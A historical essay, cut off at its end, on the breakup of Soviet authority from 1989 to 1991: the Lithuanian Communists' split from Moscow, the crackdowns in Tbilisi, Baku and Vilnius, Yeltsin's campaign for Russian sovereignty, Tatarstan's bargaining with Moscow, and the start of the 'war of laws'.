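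Some of the 855 had probably never believed in the Soviet party. Brazauskas liked to say that 3 percent of Lithuania's Communists were communists and the other 97 percent were normal people, according to Tracevskis's *President Brazauskas dead* (2010). *Rašytojai Lietuvos komunistų partijos XX suvažiavime* (2016), a study of the ten writers who were delegates, partly supports him, finding that many Lithuanians joined the party to survive and make a career, and that patriots among them had prepared the break well before the congress. But the remark was convenient for an ex-Communist politician, and at the congress itself Brazauskas talked about the coming election.

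### "More bark than bite"

The next day, the CIA assessed the vote in *USSR* (1989), a short item for senior American officials. Its analysts expected Moscow's response to be "more bark than bite", because Soviet leaders would want to keep some influence over Lithuanian politics. They thought Moscow might exclude the Lithuanians from national party decisions and take away their buildings and printing presses. Such a mild response, they thought, would probably encourage the parties in Estonia, Latvia, Georgia and perhaps Armenia to follow before their own elections in the spring. They also expected up to 20 percent of Lithuania's Communists, mainly Russians and Poles, to stay with the Soviet party.

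The next few weeks went much as they had forecast. The 160 opponents formed a separate party loyal to Moscow, and an organiser quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Tells 'Concern, Alarm' on Lithuania* claimed that 50,000 people, a quarter of the membership, would join it. Gorbachev called an emergency meeting of the Soviet Central Committee, planned for half a day. After more than eight hours and 20 speeches, the committee had agreed on nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Party Fails to Resolve Lithuania Split* (1989). Gorbachev apparently felt that he could not just annul the decision. The Lithuanians had made clear that they would ignore him, and they had good evidence that a party tied to Moscow would lose the election. In the end the committee sent Gorbachev to Lithuania to argue with them.

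Gorbachev went to Lithuania in January 1990 and told workers at a Vilnius factory that independence was a scheme dreamed up by professors. CIA's *Gorbachev's Visit to Lithuania*, written on 16 January 1990, concluded that he had failed to reverse the split or weaken the desire for secession. A poll showed that the new party had become much more popular since breaking with Moscow, and on 15 January the republic's parliament had elected Brazauskas its chairman. Gorbachev had promised a law on how a republic could secede. The CIA paper predicted that nationalists would take the offer as a sign that Moscow did not want to use force, and so as permission to go ahead.

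In February the Central Committee condemned the split and promised to help the loyal party. Gorbachev admitted that the independent party had an unprecedentedly high rating but complained that it had won this by abandoning its principles. The split affected other republics less than the CIA had first expected. This was in line with the agency's January report, in which it noted weaker support for a split among Estonian and Latvian Communists. The Estonian party voted in March to leave after a transition period. The Latvian party divided in April, but the majority stayed with Moscow.

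### Tbilisi and Baku

Soviet leaders had a recent reason to be wary of force. On 9 April 1989 soldiers had killed demonstrators in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, where crowds outside the government building were calling for secession. A commission of the Soviet parliament investigated, and the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Findings of the Commission of the USSR Congress of People’s Deputies* (1989) describes a series of blunders:

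- On 8 April helicopters flew low over the city and armoured vehicles drove past the demonstrators. This was meant to frighten them, but it brought many more people into the square.
- Commanders chose four in the morning for the operation because they expected no more than 200 people. About 10,000 were there, and the troops went ahead anyway.
- Parked buses and trolleybuses blocked most of the exits. Soldiers pushed the crowd together and used truncheons, entrenching spades and poisonous gas.

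The troops cleared the square in about twenty minutes. Nineteen people died and 290 were injured. The commission found no evidence that the demonstrators had tried to seize power. It also found that party bodies had sent the troops without legal authority and had kept no proper records, so several participants could later deny their part.

Who gave the order is still in dispute. Kramer (2022), in *Response to Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk’s review of Der Kreml und die Wende, 1989*, uses transcripts from the Georgian archives that the commission never saw. They show that Georgia's leaders made the decision under pressure from a Soviet general, although the Politburo had advised them to wait two or three more days before arresting the organisers. Kramer believes that the defence minister, Dmitrii Yazov, approved the operation and that Gorbachev did not know about it beforehand. Some of Gorbachev's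 former colleagues wrote that he did know, but by then they disliked him intensely.

Gorbachev condemned the killings. According to notes of the Politburo meeting of 20 April (Savranskaya, Blanton and Zubok 2010, *Document No. 58*), he accused the Georgian leaders of sitting in a bunker and relying only on force, and he told Yazov that the army must never again act this way without a Politburo decision. Kramer argues that his stance produced a "Tbilisi syndrome", in which separatists concluded that Moscow would no longer break up peaceful demonstrations and officers feared that Gorbachev would disown them if an operation went wrong. Republic leaders could draw a similar conclusion, because Moscow blamed Georgia's first secretary after he called in its troops, while Estonia's leaders had kept their jobs after defying Moscow five months earlier.

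The Tbilisi killings completely undermined Communist control in Georgia itself, according to Beissinger's *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* (2009). He also thinks that repression could easily have stopped the nationalist movements in 1988 and early 1989, so the killings may have discredited force at about the last moment when it would have worked.

Gorbachev used force again a week after he came back from Vilnius. On 20 January 1990, about 35,000 troops entered Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, after days of violence against the city's Armenians. The troops killed 137 civilians and wounded more than 744, according to Caucasian Knot's *Residents of Azerbaijan pay tribute to victims of "Black January"* (2020). RFE/RL's *Azerbaijan's 'Black January'* reports more than 200 deaths. Moscow said it was protecting the Armenians. Human rights observers cited in Global Voices' *Azerbaijan*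 (2009) concluded that the real aim was to stop supporters of independence from winning the elections due the following month.

If so, the operation largely succeeded, because a Communist leadership acceptable to Moscow governed Azerbaijan until the union collapsed. But the party lost much of the loyalty it still had there, and people burned their party cards at huge funerals. According to Window on Eurasia's *Black January in Baku* (2019), Azerbaijan's own Supreme Soviet met on 22 January and condemned the troops occupying Baku.

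### The election and the declaration of independence

The killings in Baku did not deter the Lithuanians, who voted on 24 February. Sąjūdis won 72 of the 90 seats decided in the first round. When the voting was over, Brazauskas's party had 23 of the 141 seats, about 16 percent and less than half of what observers had predicted in December. Leaving the Soviet party had made it more popular, but not enough to win, since anyone who wanted independence could vote for the movement that had demanded it first. The split probably saved the party from a worse result, as the Communists who had stayed with Moscow won only seven seats in the first round.

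Ryzhkov's prediction came true on the new parliament's first day. On 11 March 1990 the deputies elected Landsbergis chairman by 91 votes to Brazauskas's 38. Brazauskas won more votes than his party had seats, but he lost the republic's highest office less than three months after the congress. Later that day the deputies voted 124 to 0 to restore Lithuania's independence. Brazauskas signed the act and joined the new government as a deputy prime minister.

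The deputies said they were restoring the state that Soviet troops had occupied in 1940. On this view, Lithuania had never legally joined the union, so the secession law that Moscow passed in April did not apply to it.

### The blockade

On 7 March, before the declaration, Gorbachev told Brazauskas that Lithuania would owe the equivalent of $33 billion if it left and might have to give up Klaipėda, its main port. After the declaration he sent a series of ultimatums ordering Lithuania to withdraw it, hand in privately owned guns and stop enrolling volunteers for a defence force. Kučinskas, a lawyer at the Lithuanian foreign ministry, describes these ultimatums in detail and with open hostility. At three in the morning on 24 March, more than a hundred tanks and trucks drove past the parliament while it was in session. Three days later soldiers occupied the headquarters of Brazauskas's party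 and several of its other buildings. The CIA had expected Moscow to take the party's property as a party penalty, without using troops.

On the evening of 18 or 19 April (accounts differ), Moscow cut off Lithuania's oil. It also reduced gas supplies and stopped deliveries of sugar, metal, timber, tyres and industrial parts. Brazauskas played a leading part in managing the shortages. Landsbergis said the aim was to close factories and turn the workers against their government, but the workers did not revolt.

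Western governments gave Lithuania little help. President George Bush signed a trade agreement with Gorbachev during the blockade. The French and West German leaders, François Mitterrand and Helmut Kohl, suggested that Lithuania temporarily suspend the effects of its declaration so that talks could begin. On 29 June the parliament agreed, by 69 votes to 35, to a 100-day moratorium that would start only when negotiations began. Moscow reopened the oil pipeline the next day.

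Gorbachev had won a conditional pause in Lithuania's move to independence after about ten weeks of pressure that also hurt the Soviet economy, but the declaration still stood. The blockade may have had more effect on Lithuania's neighbours. Latvia declared independence on 4 May, while the oil was still cut off, but both Latvia and Estonia set transition periods rather than claiming full independence at once. Gorbachev ruled their acts illegal but did not blockade either republic.

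### Vilnius, January 1991

In January 1991 Moscow tried to replace the Lithuanian government. The Bukovsky Archive's *Attempted takeover in Lithuania* (2016) reproduces a report that the Soviet Central Committee received on 11 January from two of its officials in Vilnius. The officials reported that paratroopers had taken the main press building and the headquarters of Lithuania's defence department. At five that afternoon Juozas Jermalavičius, the head of ideology in the Communist party loyal to Moscow, announced at a press conference that a Committee for the National Salvation of Lithuania was taking full control. The committee was based at a factory that made radio instruments. The Lithuanian parliament called the committee's members impostors.

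Two nights later troops attacked the radio and television centre, where more than a thousand people were standing guard. According to the Macau Daily Times, a truck with loudspeakers drove around the city announcing that the committee was assuming power. Amnesty International's *USSR* gives the first official list of the dead, which had 14 names, including that of a Soviet soldier. Most of the others had been shot, and a tank had crushed one. More than 160 people were injured.

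The army held the television buildings until August, but the committee never governed anything. The party split seems to have mattered most here. In Baku the troops could prop up a Communist party that still belonged to Moscow and had officials in every district. In Vilnius most such officials had left with Brazauskas, and Moscow had only a small, unpopular party to replace them with. Gorbachev also stopped short of storming the parliament, where large crowds had gathered, so nobody can say whether greater violence would have succeeded. Beissinger thinks the Soviet state could easily have crushed the Balts if they had been alone. By 1991 they were no longer alone, and Boris Yeltsin had taken their side.

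The attack considerably weakened Gorbachev's standing abroad. Bergmane (2020) shows in *Is this the end of perestroika?* that pressure from Western Europe and domestic critics hardened the American position within a week, and that the US government became less inclined to put Gorbachev first. In Lithuania, more than 90 percent of voters in a referendum on 9 February supported independence.

For the next seven months the republic had two sets of institutions, as LRT's *We remember the January 13 events* (2026) recounts from interviews with people who ran the Lithuanian ones. Each side had its own prosecutor's office. Soviet forces attacked Lithuanian border and customs posts 35 times in 1991, and an attack by Soviet riot police at Medininkai on 31 July killed seven people. Meanwhile the prime minister, Gediminas Vagnorius, was winning over the managers of factories that answered to Moscow.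 A new law required them to earn the state 7 percent on its capital and let them keep any profit above that, and one after another they moved to Lithuanian jurisdiction.

### What became of the two parties' leaders

Brazauskas recovered from his 1990 defeat. His party renamed itself the Democratic Labour Party, and in February 1993 he won the presidency with 60 percent of the vote. He served until 1998 and was prime minister from 2001 to 2006, during which time Lithuania joined NATO and the European Union. He remained popular despite corruption scandals that damaged his reputation. Russia awarded him its Order of Honour a few days before he died in June 2010.

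The leaders of the party that had stayed loyal fared much worse. Mykolas Burokevičius, its first secretary, and Jermalavičius left for Russia or Belarus after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. They were arrested in 1994 and sent back to Lithuania, where a court convicted them.

None of this was predictable in December 1989. Brazauskas later said that he was on an arrest list in January 1991. *The Economist* wrote in its obituary of him that he would have stood trial as a traitor if either the January operation or the August coup had succeeded.

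## Russia, 1990 to 1991: Yeltsin, and the republics inside Russia

On 12 June 1990 Russia's parliament declared that Russian law outranked Soviet law. Estonia and Lithuania had already defied Moscow, but they were on the edge of the union. Russia was at its centre, and the chairman of its parliament, Boris Yeltsin, worked in the same city as Gorbachev. By the end of August a republic inside Russia had challenged Yeltsin's government in the same way, by declaring that its own law outranked Russia's.

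### A republic with no party of its own

Russia covered three quarters of Soviet territory, had more than half of the country's 280 million people and produced 70 percent of its industrial and farm output, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Laws to Supersede National Law*. Yet it had fewer governing institutions of its own than Estonia did. *Discussions About the State Sovereignty of Russia at the First Congress*, a Russian study of the debates of 1990, notes that most republics had their own Communist Party and nomenklatura, which exercised power quite independently. Russia had neither, and its regional party chiefs reported straight to the central party. An ambitious official in Siberia therefore could not rise through a republic's party and hoped for a job at the centre.

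Soviet leaders had good reason to deny Russia its own Communist Party. A Russian party would have contained more than half of all Soviet Communists, and its head could have rivalled the general secretary. Some political scientists also think a federation with one dominant region is unstable, and Soviet leaders dealt with this by leaving Russia almost no means of governing itself.

Russia had a Supreme Soviet and a government, but Far Outliers' *Russia’s Vote for Sovereignty, 1990* (2019), an extract from a book by the journalist Conor O'Clery, calls the parliament a decoration. Even in the summer of 1990, Russia's leader could not raise taxes, had no army and could not speak on Kremlin-controlled state television. Yeltsin's staff began collecting weapons to protect themselves, and within a year they had 60 assault rifles, 100 pistols and two bulletproof jackets.

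### Yeltsin's second career

Yeltsin had run the party in Sverdlovsk, an industrial region in the Urals, until Gorbachev brought him to Moscow to join the reformers. He took over the city's party organisation and became a candidate member of the Politburo. In the autumn of 1987 he complained that reform was too slow, and he lost both positions. Von Geldern, in *Eltsin and Russian Sovereignty*, thinks that Yeltsin gained credibility from his time away from a floundering leadership. In March 1989 he won a seat in the union Congress with 90 percent of the vote in Moscow, where almost all the party officials who stood lost, according to a note in the National Security Archive's Politburo transcript.

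Yeltsin led a minority in the union Congress. In March 1990 Russia elected its own Congress, where he had a better chance of winning a majority. About 920 of its roughly 1,060 deputies belonged to the Communist Party, as Yeltsin still did, but around 350 deputies supported the programme of Democratic Russia, a bloc of radical reformers. To become chairman he needed 531 votes, a majority of the whole Congress, so he had to find about 180 outside the bloc.

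Gorbachev campaigned against Yeltsin and openly backed Alexander Vlasov, Russia's prime minister, but Vlasov withdrew before the first ballot because he could not win. Ivan Polozkov, a hard-liner, stood instead. He received fewer votes on the second ballot than on the first, so Vlasov returned for the third. Archontology's *Boris El'cin* gives the full count for the three ballots, in which deputies voted for or against each candidate separately. The first three rows below show the votes on Yeltsin.

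| Date (1990) | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Yeltsin as chairman | 497 | 535 |
| 26 May | Yeltsin as chairman | 503 | 529 |
| 29 May | Yeltsin as chairman | 535 | 502 |
| 8 June | Clause on the primacy of Russian law | 544 | 271 |
| 12 June | Declaration of sovereignty | 907 | 13 (9 abstained) |

Yeltsin finished 68 votes ahead of Vlasov, who got 467. Newspapers often wrote that Yeltsin won by four votes, but four was his margin over the required majority, according to the Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, *Yeltsin Chosen to Lead Largest Soviet Republic* (1990).

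Either way, Gorbachev had failed to choose the leader of the largest republic, and he had no power to dismiss the winner.

### Why the Communists voted for sovereignty

Yeltsin explained his plans at a press conference on 30 May, and *Excerpts from Boris Yeltsin and Russia’s Democratic Transformation* reprints part of it. He said the Soviet pyramid had to be "turned upside down", with Russian laws standing above union laws and Russia making treaties with its neighbours without going through the centre. He did not propose secession, but he advised the union to remember that Russia had the right to secede. He also said the union would be stronger if its republics were more independent.

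On 8 June the Congress voted first on the most contentious part, approving a clause that suspended Soviet laws on Russian territory where they conflicted with Russia's sovereign rights. Ivan Rymorov, a deputy and lieutenant general, wanted softer wording because he thought no single republic could settle defence questions. Gorbachev played down the vote as preliminary and warned that Russians would not tolerate anyone who pushed them towards breaking up the union.

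By 12 June, opposition to the clause had almost vanished. At least 363 deputies who had not supported it on 8 June now voted for a declaration that contained it. At least 314 of the 467 deputies who had backed Vlasov against Yeltsin two weeks earlier must also have voted for the declaration, because only about 150 members of the Congress did not.

Sergei Shakhrai, a deputy at the time and later one of Yeltsin's main legal advisers, explained why loyal Communists voted for sovereignty in an interview with Zagorodnov (2013), *June 12*. According to Shakhrai, the Soviet leadership planned to raise the twenty autonomous republics to the rank of union republics in exchange for their support for removing the right of secession from the constitution. The Soviet Union would then have had 35 republics, none of which could legally leave. The sixteen autonomous republics inside Russia made up 51 percent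 of its territory, with about 20 million people and a large share of its natural resources. Shakhrai says these Communists wanted to keep Russia in one piece and thought their vote was saving the Soviet Union.

The law that Moscow passed on 26 April 1990 was milder than this plan. It made the autonomous republics "subjects" of the Soviet federation, which tied them directly to the centre. It gave them much the same economic and cultural rights as union republics and let them suspend unlawful orders from Soviet ministries. But they stayed inside their union republics, only union republics could secede, and Soviet law remained supreme.

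Russian deputies could still see a threat in the details. An autonomous republic's relations with its union republic would now depend partly on treaties between them, and either could take a dispute to the centre. Only the centre could change an autonomous republic's status, so it could raise Tatarstan's status later without Russia's consent.

Shakhrai weakens his own account, however, by saying that the plan for 35 republics was secret and that he and his colleagues learned of it from Politburo minutes declassified in 1992. The deputies of June 1990 therefore cannot have been reacting to the plan, though they may well have been reacting to the April law, which was public. The text of the declaration gives him some support. By his account, it ruled out any challenge to Russia's territory without the participation of Russia's parliament. It also stated the need for much wider rights for the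 autonomous republics, according to the Presidential Library's *Declaration of State Sovereignty of the RSFSR adopted*. This suggests that the deputies wanted to win those republics' loyalty by offering them more than the centre did.

A loyal Communist also risked little by voting for sovereignty. The declaration had no legal force in itself, as the Roanoke Times' *Russia Proclaims Sovereignty* (1990) reported. Yeltsin's deputy, Ruslan Khasbulatov, assured reporters that Russia's fate lay within the Soviet Union. Candidates had campaigned on sovereignty that spring, so many deputies would have had to explain a vote against it to their voters.

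Conservative Communists also opposed Gorbachev. About a week after the declaration, they founded a Russian Communist Party, which Soviet leaders had always avoided creating, and chose Polozkov to lead it. They wanted a base from which to resist Gorbachev's reforms, so stronger Russian institutions suited them as well as Yeltsin, who wanted to use those institutions to speed the reforms up.

### Yeltsin's motives

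Von Geldern describes the struggle between Yeltsin and Gorbachev as often personal, and Yeltsin had good reason to resent Gorbachev. Hahn, in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Russian Federal State*, also thinks that Yeltsin used Russia's institutions to weaken Gorbachev, though partly to make him reform faster. The timing fits a rivalry. Yeltsin led the reformers in the union parliament in 1989, and he turned Russian sovereignty into a programme for government once Russia had a parliament he could hope to lead.

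Yeltsin was already impatient with the pace of economic reform in 1987, when he lost his place in the leadership for speaking out. A man thinking only of his career would have kept quiet. By 1990 the shops were empty, and O'Clery writes that Yeltsin and his allies hoped sovereignty would give Russia enough power to get out of the crisis. The state of the economy helps explain why he wanted power, but he sought it in a republic because Gorbachev controlled the centre and was not going to let him back in.

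Yeltsin also argued that Russia was subsidising the other republics. He said Russians lived worse than people elsewhere in the union because the centre set low prices for the raw materials that Russia sold to other republics. His claim about the subsidy had substance, because Russia held about three quarters of the country's oil, gas, coal, gold and diamonds and sold fuel to its neighbours far below world prices. But he exaggerated how badly Russians lived by comparison, since people in Central Asia were poorer. The complaint appealed even to deputies who disliked Yeltsin, and it made it easier for Russia to cut its payments to the union budget later.

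Rivalry explains Yeltsin's speed and choice of target better than the other two motives do. It cannot explain the 907 votes for sovereignty, because more deputies wanted sovereignty than wanted Yeltsin. There is also no good evidence that he meant to destroy the union in 1990. He later wrote that the word "sovereignty" had started the clock on the last hour of the Soviet empire, but at the time he was promising a stronger union. Von Geldern regards him as a brilliant improviser who seemed unaware of where his actions might lead.

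### From chairman to president

Yeltsin was still vulnerable after the declaration. Gorbachev controlled the KGB and the central bank, and Yeltsin feared that the system would eat him "bit by bit". In July 1990 he told a congress of the Soviet Communist Party that he was leaving the party, and walked out. About forty minutes later he received Mintimer Shaimiev, the leader of Tatarstan, who had an appointment. Shaimiev recalls in Kazan magazine's *We must change ourselves and the country and republic will change* (2007) that Yeltsin was pacing the floor in great distress and said he had served the party all his life.

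Yeltsin was vulnerable in the Russian parliament. In a television appearance in February 1991, he called for Gorbachev to resign. Two days later six leading deputies demanded a special session to consider removing Yeltsin, and accused him of drawing Russia into a futile struggle with the centre. The Los Angeles Times' *Ouster of Yeltsin Sought for Attack on Gorbachev* noted that a few defections would be enough to remove him. The Supreme Soviet agreed to call the full Congress but could not agree on a date.

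A popular election offered a way out of this dependence. In a March 1991 referendum, Russian voters approved creating a presidency, and the Congress then passed the necessary laws, according to The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1991 Boris Yeltsin Elected President*. The election took place on 12 June, the first anniversary of the declaration. More than 75 percent of Russia's 105 million voters took part, and Yeltsin beat five rivals in the first round with 57 percent. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the former Soviet prime minister, came a distant second.

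Yeltsin depended heavily on urban voters, according to early returns in the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Appears Headed for First-Ballot Victory*. In Stavropol, where Gorbachev had worked for years as a party official, Yeltsin won 65 percent of the urban vote but only 35 percent of the rural vote. Still, he now had a mandate from the public, which Gorbachev had never sought. The deputies who had nearly rejected him in May 1990 could no longer replace him with a few more votes. In December 1991 he joined the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus in agreeing to end the union.

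### Tatarstan makes the same claim

Tatarstan lies on the Volga, about 700 kilometres east of Moscow. Tatars, a mainly Muslim people, made up about half of its population, and most of the others were Russians. It had large oilfields, an aircraft industry and KAMAZ, a giant truck factory. Shenfield's *Tataria and Chechnya*, a comparison based partly on interviews with politicians and negotiators, finds that Tatars ran much of the republic by the late 1980s, with 57 percent of party posts and 64 percent of the top jobs in enterprises and organisations. Tatars had asked for Tatarstan to be made a union republic at least as early as 1977, during discussions of the new Soviet constitution.

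Shaimiev became first secretary in Tatarstan in 1989. By his own account, the regional party committee chose him in two rounds of voting and he went before the Politburo only afterwards, whereas in Lithuania in 1974 the Politburo had approved the candidate first. About six months into the job, he told his colleagues he would give it up and stay on as chairman of the republic's Supreme Soviet. He gave the local party secretaries fifteen days to choose between their party and state posts. He says some regarded him almost as a traitor, but 70 percent chose the state. Shaimiev was looking back after a long and successful presidency and may be exaggerating his foresight, but he had evidently noticed that party posts were becoming less desirable than state ones.

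Yeltsin came to Kazan, Tatarstan's capital, in early August 1990 and told the Tatars to take as much sovereignty as they could swallow. The historian Jane Burbank places the remark in his presidential campaign of spring 1991. Hahn gives the date as 5 August 1990, and other accounts also connect it with that summer's visit. It was a surprising thing for the leader of Russia to say, and there are at least three explanations:

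- Hahn sees a counter-offer to Gorbachev, who was courting the autonomous republics with a higher status. (He treats the April law itself as a response to Yeltsin, although it came a month before Yeltsin became chairman.)
- Dmitry Oreshkin, a Russian political analyst interviewed in Realnoe Vremya's *Mintimer Shaimiyev was politically wise, and Boris Yeltsin wasn’t a bloodsucker* (2020), accepts that Yeltsin was competing with Gorbachev but adds that he had no means of forcing the regions to obey.
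- Shakhrai says that it was Yeltsin's way of fighting separatism when he had no effective economic or military options.

Yeltsin became much less generous once Gorbachev was no longer a threat, which suggests that competition with Gorbachev mattered a good deal. Oreshkin's point also holds up well, since Yeltsin repeatedly tried and failed to impose his will on Tatarstan.

Tatarstan's Supreme Soviet took up Yeltsin's invitation and declared sovereignty on 30 August 1990. Rafael Khakimov, Shaimiev's adviser, describes the drafting in Realnoe Vremya's *On 30 August 1990, all people celebrated* (2016). A group of about 30 people, including Tatar nationalists and supporters of Moscow, argued over a long text clause by clause. Shaimiev asked them to prepare a short version just in case. He could have passed the declaration with a simple majority but insisted on consensus. The session went on until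 about midnight, with crowds of supporters and opponents in the square outside.

Tatarstan adopted the short version of its *Declaration on the State Sovereignty of the Tatar Soviet Socialist Republic*, which turned the autonomous republic into a "Soviet Socialist Republic", the title that union republics used. The declaration claimed the land and natural resources as the exclusive property of the Tatar people and made Tatarstan's laws supreme on its territory. It also guaranteed equal rights to all nationalities and equal status to the Russian and Tatar languages. Russian and Soviet laws would stay in force unless they contradicted the declaration. The text did not specify whether Tatarstan still belonged to Russia. It mentioned agreements with Russia and Tatarstan's participation in signing the new union treaty, so nationalists and supporters of Moscow could interpret it differently.

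Shaimiev could also describe the declaration differently to different audiences. Hahn points out that Shaimiev, still a leading member of the Soviet Communist Party, could tell its hard-liners that Tatar sovereignty was weakening Yeltsin.

### The cascade

Kahn (2000), in *The parade of sovereignties*, treats the declarations of 1990 and 1991 as a cascade. He uses documents and extensive field interviews, with Tatarstan as his case study, to examine how the declarations of union republics, autonomous republics and smaller units were related, and what else might explain their content and timing.

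The timing of Tatarstan's declaration fits the idea of a cascade well. It came eleven weeks after Russia's, and Shaimiev said that Tatarstan did not hesitate to follow when Russia, which had had hardly any rights in the union, declared its sovereignty. Tatarstan's deputies could use the same argument, since Tatarstan had hardly any rights in Russia. Yeltsin could not easily object, because he had just made the same claim for Russia and had encouraged it in Kazan.

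The earlier sovereignty declarations explain when Tatars acted better than they explain what Tatars wanted. Tatars had been seeking a higher rank for their republic for at least thirteen years, and under the April law the autonomous republics were already members of the federation in their own right. Russia's declaration gave them a precedent and a good moment to act.

Other parts of Russia followed Tatarstan's example. Chechen-Ingushetia, an autonomous republic in the Caucasus, declared sovereignty on 27 November 1990. Later the governor of Sverdlovsk, Yeltsin's home region, proclaimed a "Urals Republic". The region had no ethnic claim, but he wanted the privileges that the ethnic republics had obtained. Some districts within regions even set up customs posts, according to Hahn.

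### Yeltsin in Gorbachev's position

In 1991 the autonomous republics had more to fear from Russia than from the union. Gorbachev was negotiating a new union treaty with the union republics, which wanted to keep the autonomous republics out of the bargaining. The autonomous republics offered the union government their support in return for a part in the negotiations. In the March 1991 referendum on preserving the union, 87.5 percent of voters in Tatarstan voted yes, compared with 71 percent in Russia as a whole. Shaimiev, Tatarstan's leader, would sign the treaty only if it listed Tatarstan alongside the union republics, not under Russia.

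When hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow that August, Shaimiev flew to meet one of their leaders and then backed the coup on the radio. Police in Kazan dispersed 600 of its opponents. After the coup failed, Yeltsin sent Shakhrai to Kazan to arrange Shaimiev's removal. The Tatar parliament met on 29 August with Shakhrai present but did not put the removal on its agenda. Tatar nationalists had wanted Shaimiev out too, but they rallied to him within days because they feared for the republic's sovereignty. Yeltsin had learned, as Gorbachev had with him, that a leader with the support of his own parliament is very hard to remove from outside.

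In November 1991 Yeltsin declared a state of emergency in Chechnya, after nationalists under the air force general Jokhar Dudayev had overthrown the republic's Communist leadership. Russian soldiers landed without their equipment, which was on another plane, and Chechen fighters surrounded them. The main forces still answered to Gorbachev, so Yeltsin asked him for help. Gorbachev refused, and reminded Yeltsin of his own opposition to a state of emergency in Lithuania.

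Tatarstan's confrontation with Russia came after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its parliament called a referendum for 21 March 1992, asking voters whether the republic was a sovereign state that dealt with Russia through equal treaties. Federal prosecutors warned every official involved in writing that they could face criminal charges. According to one of Shenfield's sources, prosecutors also had instructions to close the polling stations on the morning of the vote, but nobody carried them out. Of those who voted, 61.4 percent said yes, and within days Yeltsin had accepted the need for a special treaty. At the end of the month, he concluded the Federation Treaty with all of Russia's regions except Tatarstan and Chechnya, which refused to sign.

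The negotiations took almost two years. Valery Tishkov, a federal negotiator, met the Tatar delegation at the railway station with flowers, as if they represented a foreign country. The two sides got past many disagreements with ambiguous wording, and an American specialist helped by telling them about Puerto Rico's relationship with the United States. By August 1992 they had initialled a draft. Yeltsin's ministers attacked it, and his vice-president called it the end of Russia. Yeltsin decided to work first on separate agreements about particular areas of government and the economy.

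In late 1993 both sides became more anxious to reach an agreement. That October Yeltsin used troops against the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the Tatar leaders wondered whether he might do the same in Kazan. In December a Russian nationalist party did well in the federal elections, so Tatarstan could expect worse terms if it waited. Shaimiev wrote to Yeltsin urging him to settle quickly, and the two met several times.

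Russia and Tatarstan signed the treaty on 15 February 1994. The text no longer included the word "sovereignty", but it called Tatarstan "a state united with the Russian Federation". Hahn reports that later agreements allowed the republic to keep 75 percent of the taxes collected on its territory, when most regions kept about half. Tatarstan also kept control of its oil company, Tatneft, and Khakimov considers this one of the most important gains of the campaign.

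### Why Tatarstan bargained and stayed

Independence would have been very difficult for Tatarstan. Russian territory surrounds it, its oil travelled through Russian pipelines, and many Russians lived in its towns. *The “Tatarstan Model”* (2024) argues that Shaimiev knew he could not win full independence and decided to take advantage of how vague the word "sovereignty" was. It quotes a later book in which Kahn describes sovereignty as "never absolute, always partial" and divided among several levels of government. A leader who sees sovereignty this way can trade some of it for money or recognition, which is much harder to do with independence.

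Shaimiev also had less reason to take risks than a revolutionary would. Shenfield concludes that the nationalists wanted independence for its own sake, whereas the Tatar establishment mainly wanted to keep stability and its own power. The establishment already ran the republic's government and much of its industry. The radicals were useful to Shaimiev because he could present himself to Moscow as the moderate alternative. In October 1991, demonstrators tried to storm the parliament and eleven people were hurt. Two days later, he banned paramilitary groups. The nationalists' "national guard" claimed to have 3,000 men but never found many weapons.

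The comparison with Chechnya makes it clearer how much the local elite mattered. Stalin deported the Chechens in 1944, and about a third of them died on the way or soon after they arrived. After their return, ethnic Russians ran the republic until June 1989, when Doku Zavgayev became its first Chechen party leader. Like Shaimiev, he tried to take over the nationalists' slogans, and his parliament passed a similar declaration. But he had only two years to build a following, many Chechens remembered his service to the old administration, and his opponents could get guns easily. After the August coup, Moscow refused to support him because it considered him a reactionary. It then faced Dudayev, and their talks failed repeatedly until Yeltsin sent in the army in December 1994.

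Moscow's weakness gave Shaimiev room to bargain. PONARS Eurasia's *Russian State Nationalism vs. Local Nationalisms* describes Tatarstan as virtually independent from 1990 to 1993, while Yeltsin was fighting first Gorbachev and then the Russian parliament. Tatarstan had to make its largest concessions in the last months before the treaty, when Moscow was no longer weak.

Participants disagree about how close Moscow and Tatarstan came to violence. Several Tatars told Shenfield that army divisions had encircled the republic before the 1992 referendum, but his informants in Moscow called this preposterous, and nobody has produced documents to prove it. Khakimov believes that Moscow held back because its security services found Russians and Tatars equally supportive of the republic's leaders. But a statistical analysis of the vote that Shenfield cites found that results closely followed each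 district's ethnic make-up, and that only about 10 percent of Russians had voted for sovereignty. Even so, Moscow may have held back partly because it wrongly believed that the republic was united.

Personal trust helped too. Emil Payin, one of Shenfield's Moscow informants, said that without Shaimiev there would have been no treaty. This may undervalue the other reasons for a settlement, but the agreement did depend heavily on Yeltsin and Shaimiev, and neither parliament ever ratified it. After Vladimir Putin succeeded Yeltsin in 2000, he set about ending the special arrangements, and by April 2002 he had cancelled or let lapse 30 of the 42 treaties that Russian regions had signed with Moscow, most of them modelled on Tatarstan's.

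## The war of laws over taxes, banks and factories

A declaration of sovereignty changed little by itself. Ministries in Moscow still ran most large factories, the Soviet state bank still handled their money, and taxes still reached the central government through the same accounts. Between 1989 and 1991 the republics tried to take over all three, and the central government passed laws to stop them, a conflict Russians called the war of laws. Most of it was about money, which the central government had nearly run out of by the end of November 1991.

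### Which law to obey

A dispute usually began when a republic's parliament suspended a Soviet law on its territory, as Estonia had claimed the right to do in 1988, or passed a law that contradicted it. Soviet authorities then declared the republic's act void, and the republic ignored the ruling. On 24 October 1990 the Russian parliament passed a law setting its own conditions for applying Soviet acts in Russia. The Soviet parliament passed a law the same day reaffirming that Soviet laws were binding everywhere in the union.

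No court had the authority to settle such a conflict, so factory directors, bank managers and tax officials had to choose which of two contradictory orders to obey. Keller (1992), in *Soviet Union and Republics*, points out that a factory depended both on its ministry in Moscow and on the government and party bodies where it was located. Directors had rarely had to take sides while all of these bodies answered to the same party leadership. By 1990 they had to guess which side could help or harm them more.

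Keller, an economist, finished his analysis just before the attempted coup of August 1991 and added a preface afterwards. In the preface he argues that a federation needs a central government that can make lower governments follow the rules, and that the Soviet centre had probably lost this ability even before the coup.

### A law on leaving the union

The secession law of 3 April 1990 set out a long procedure:

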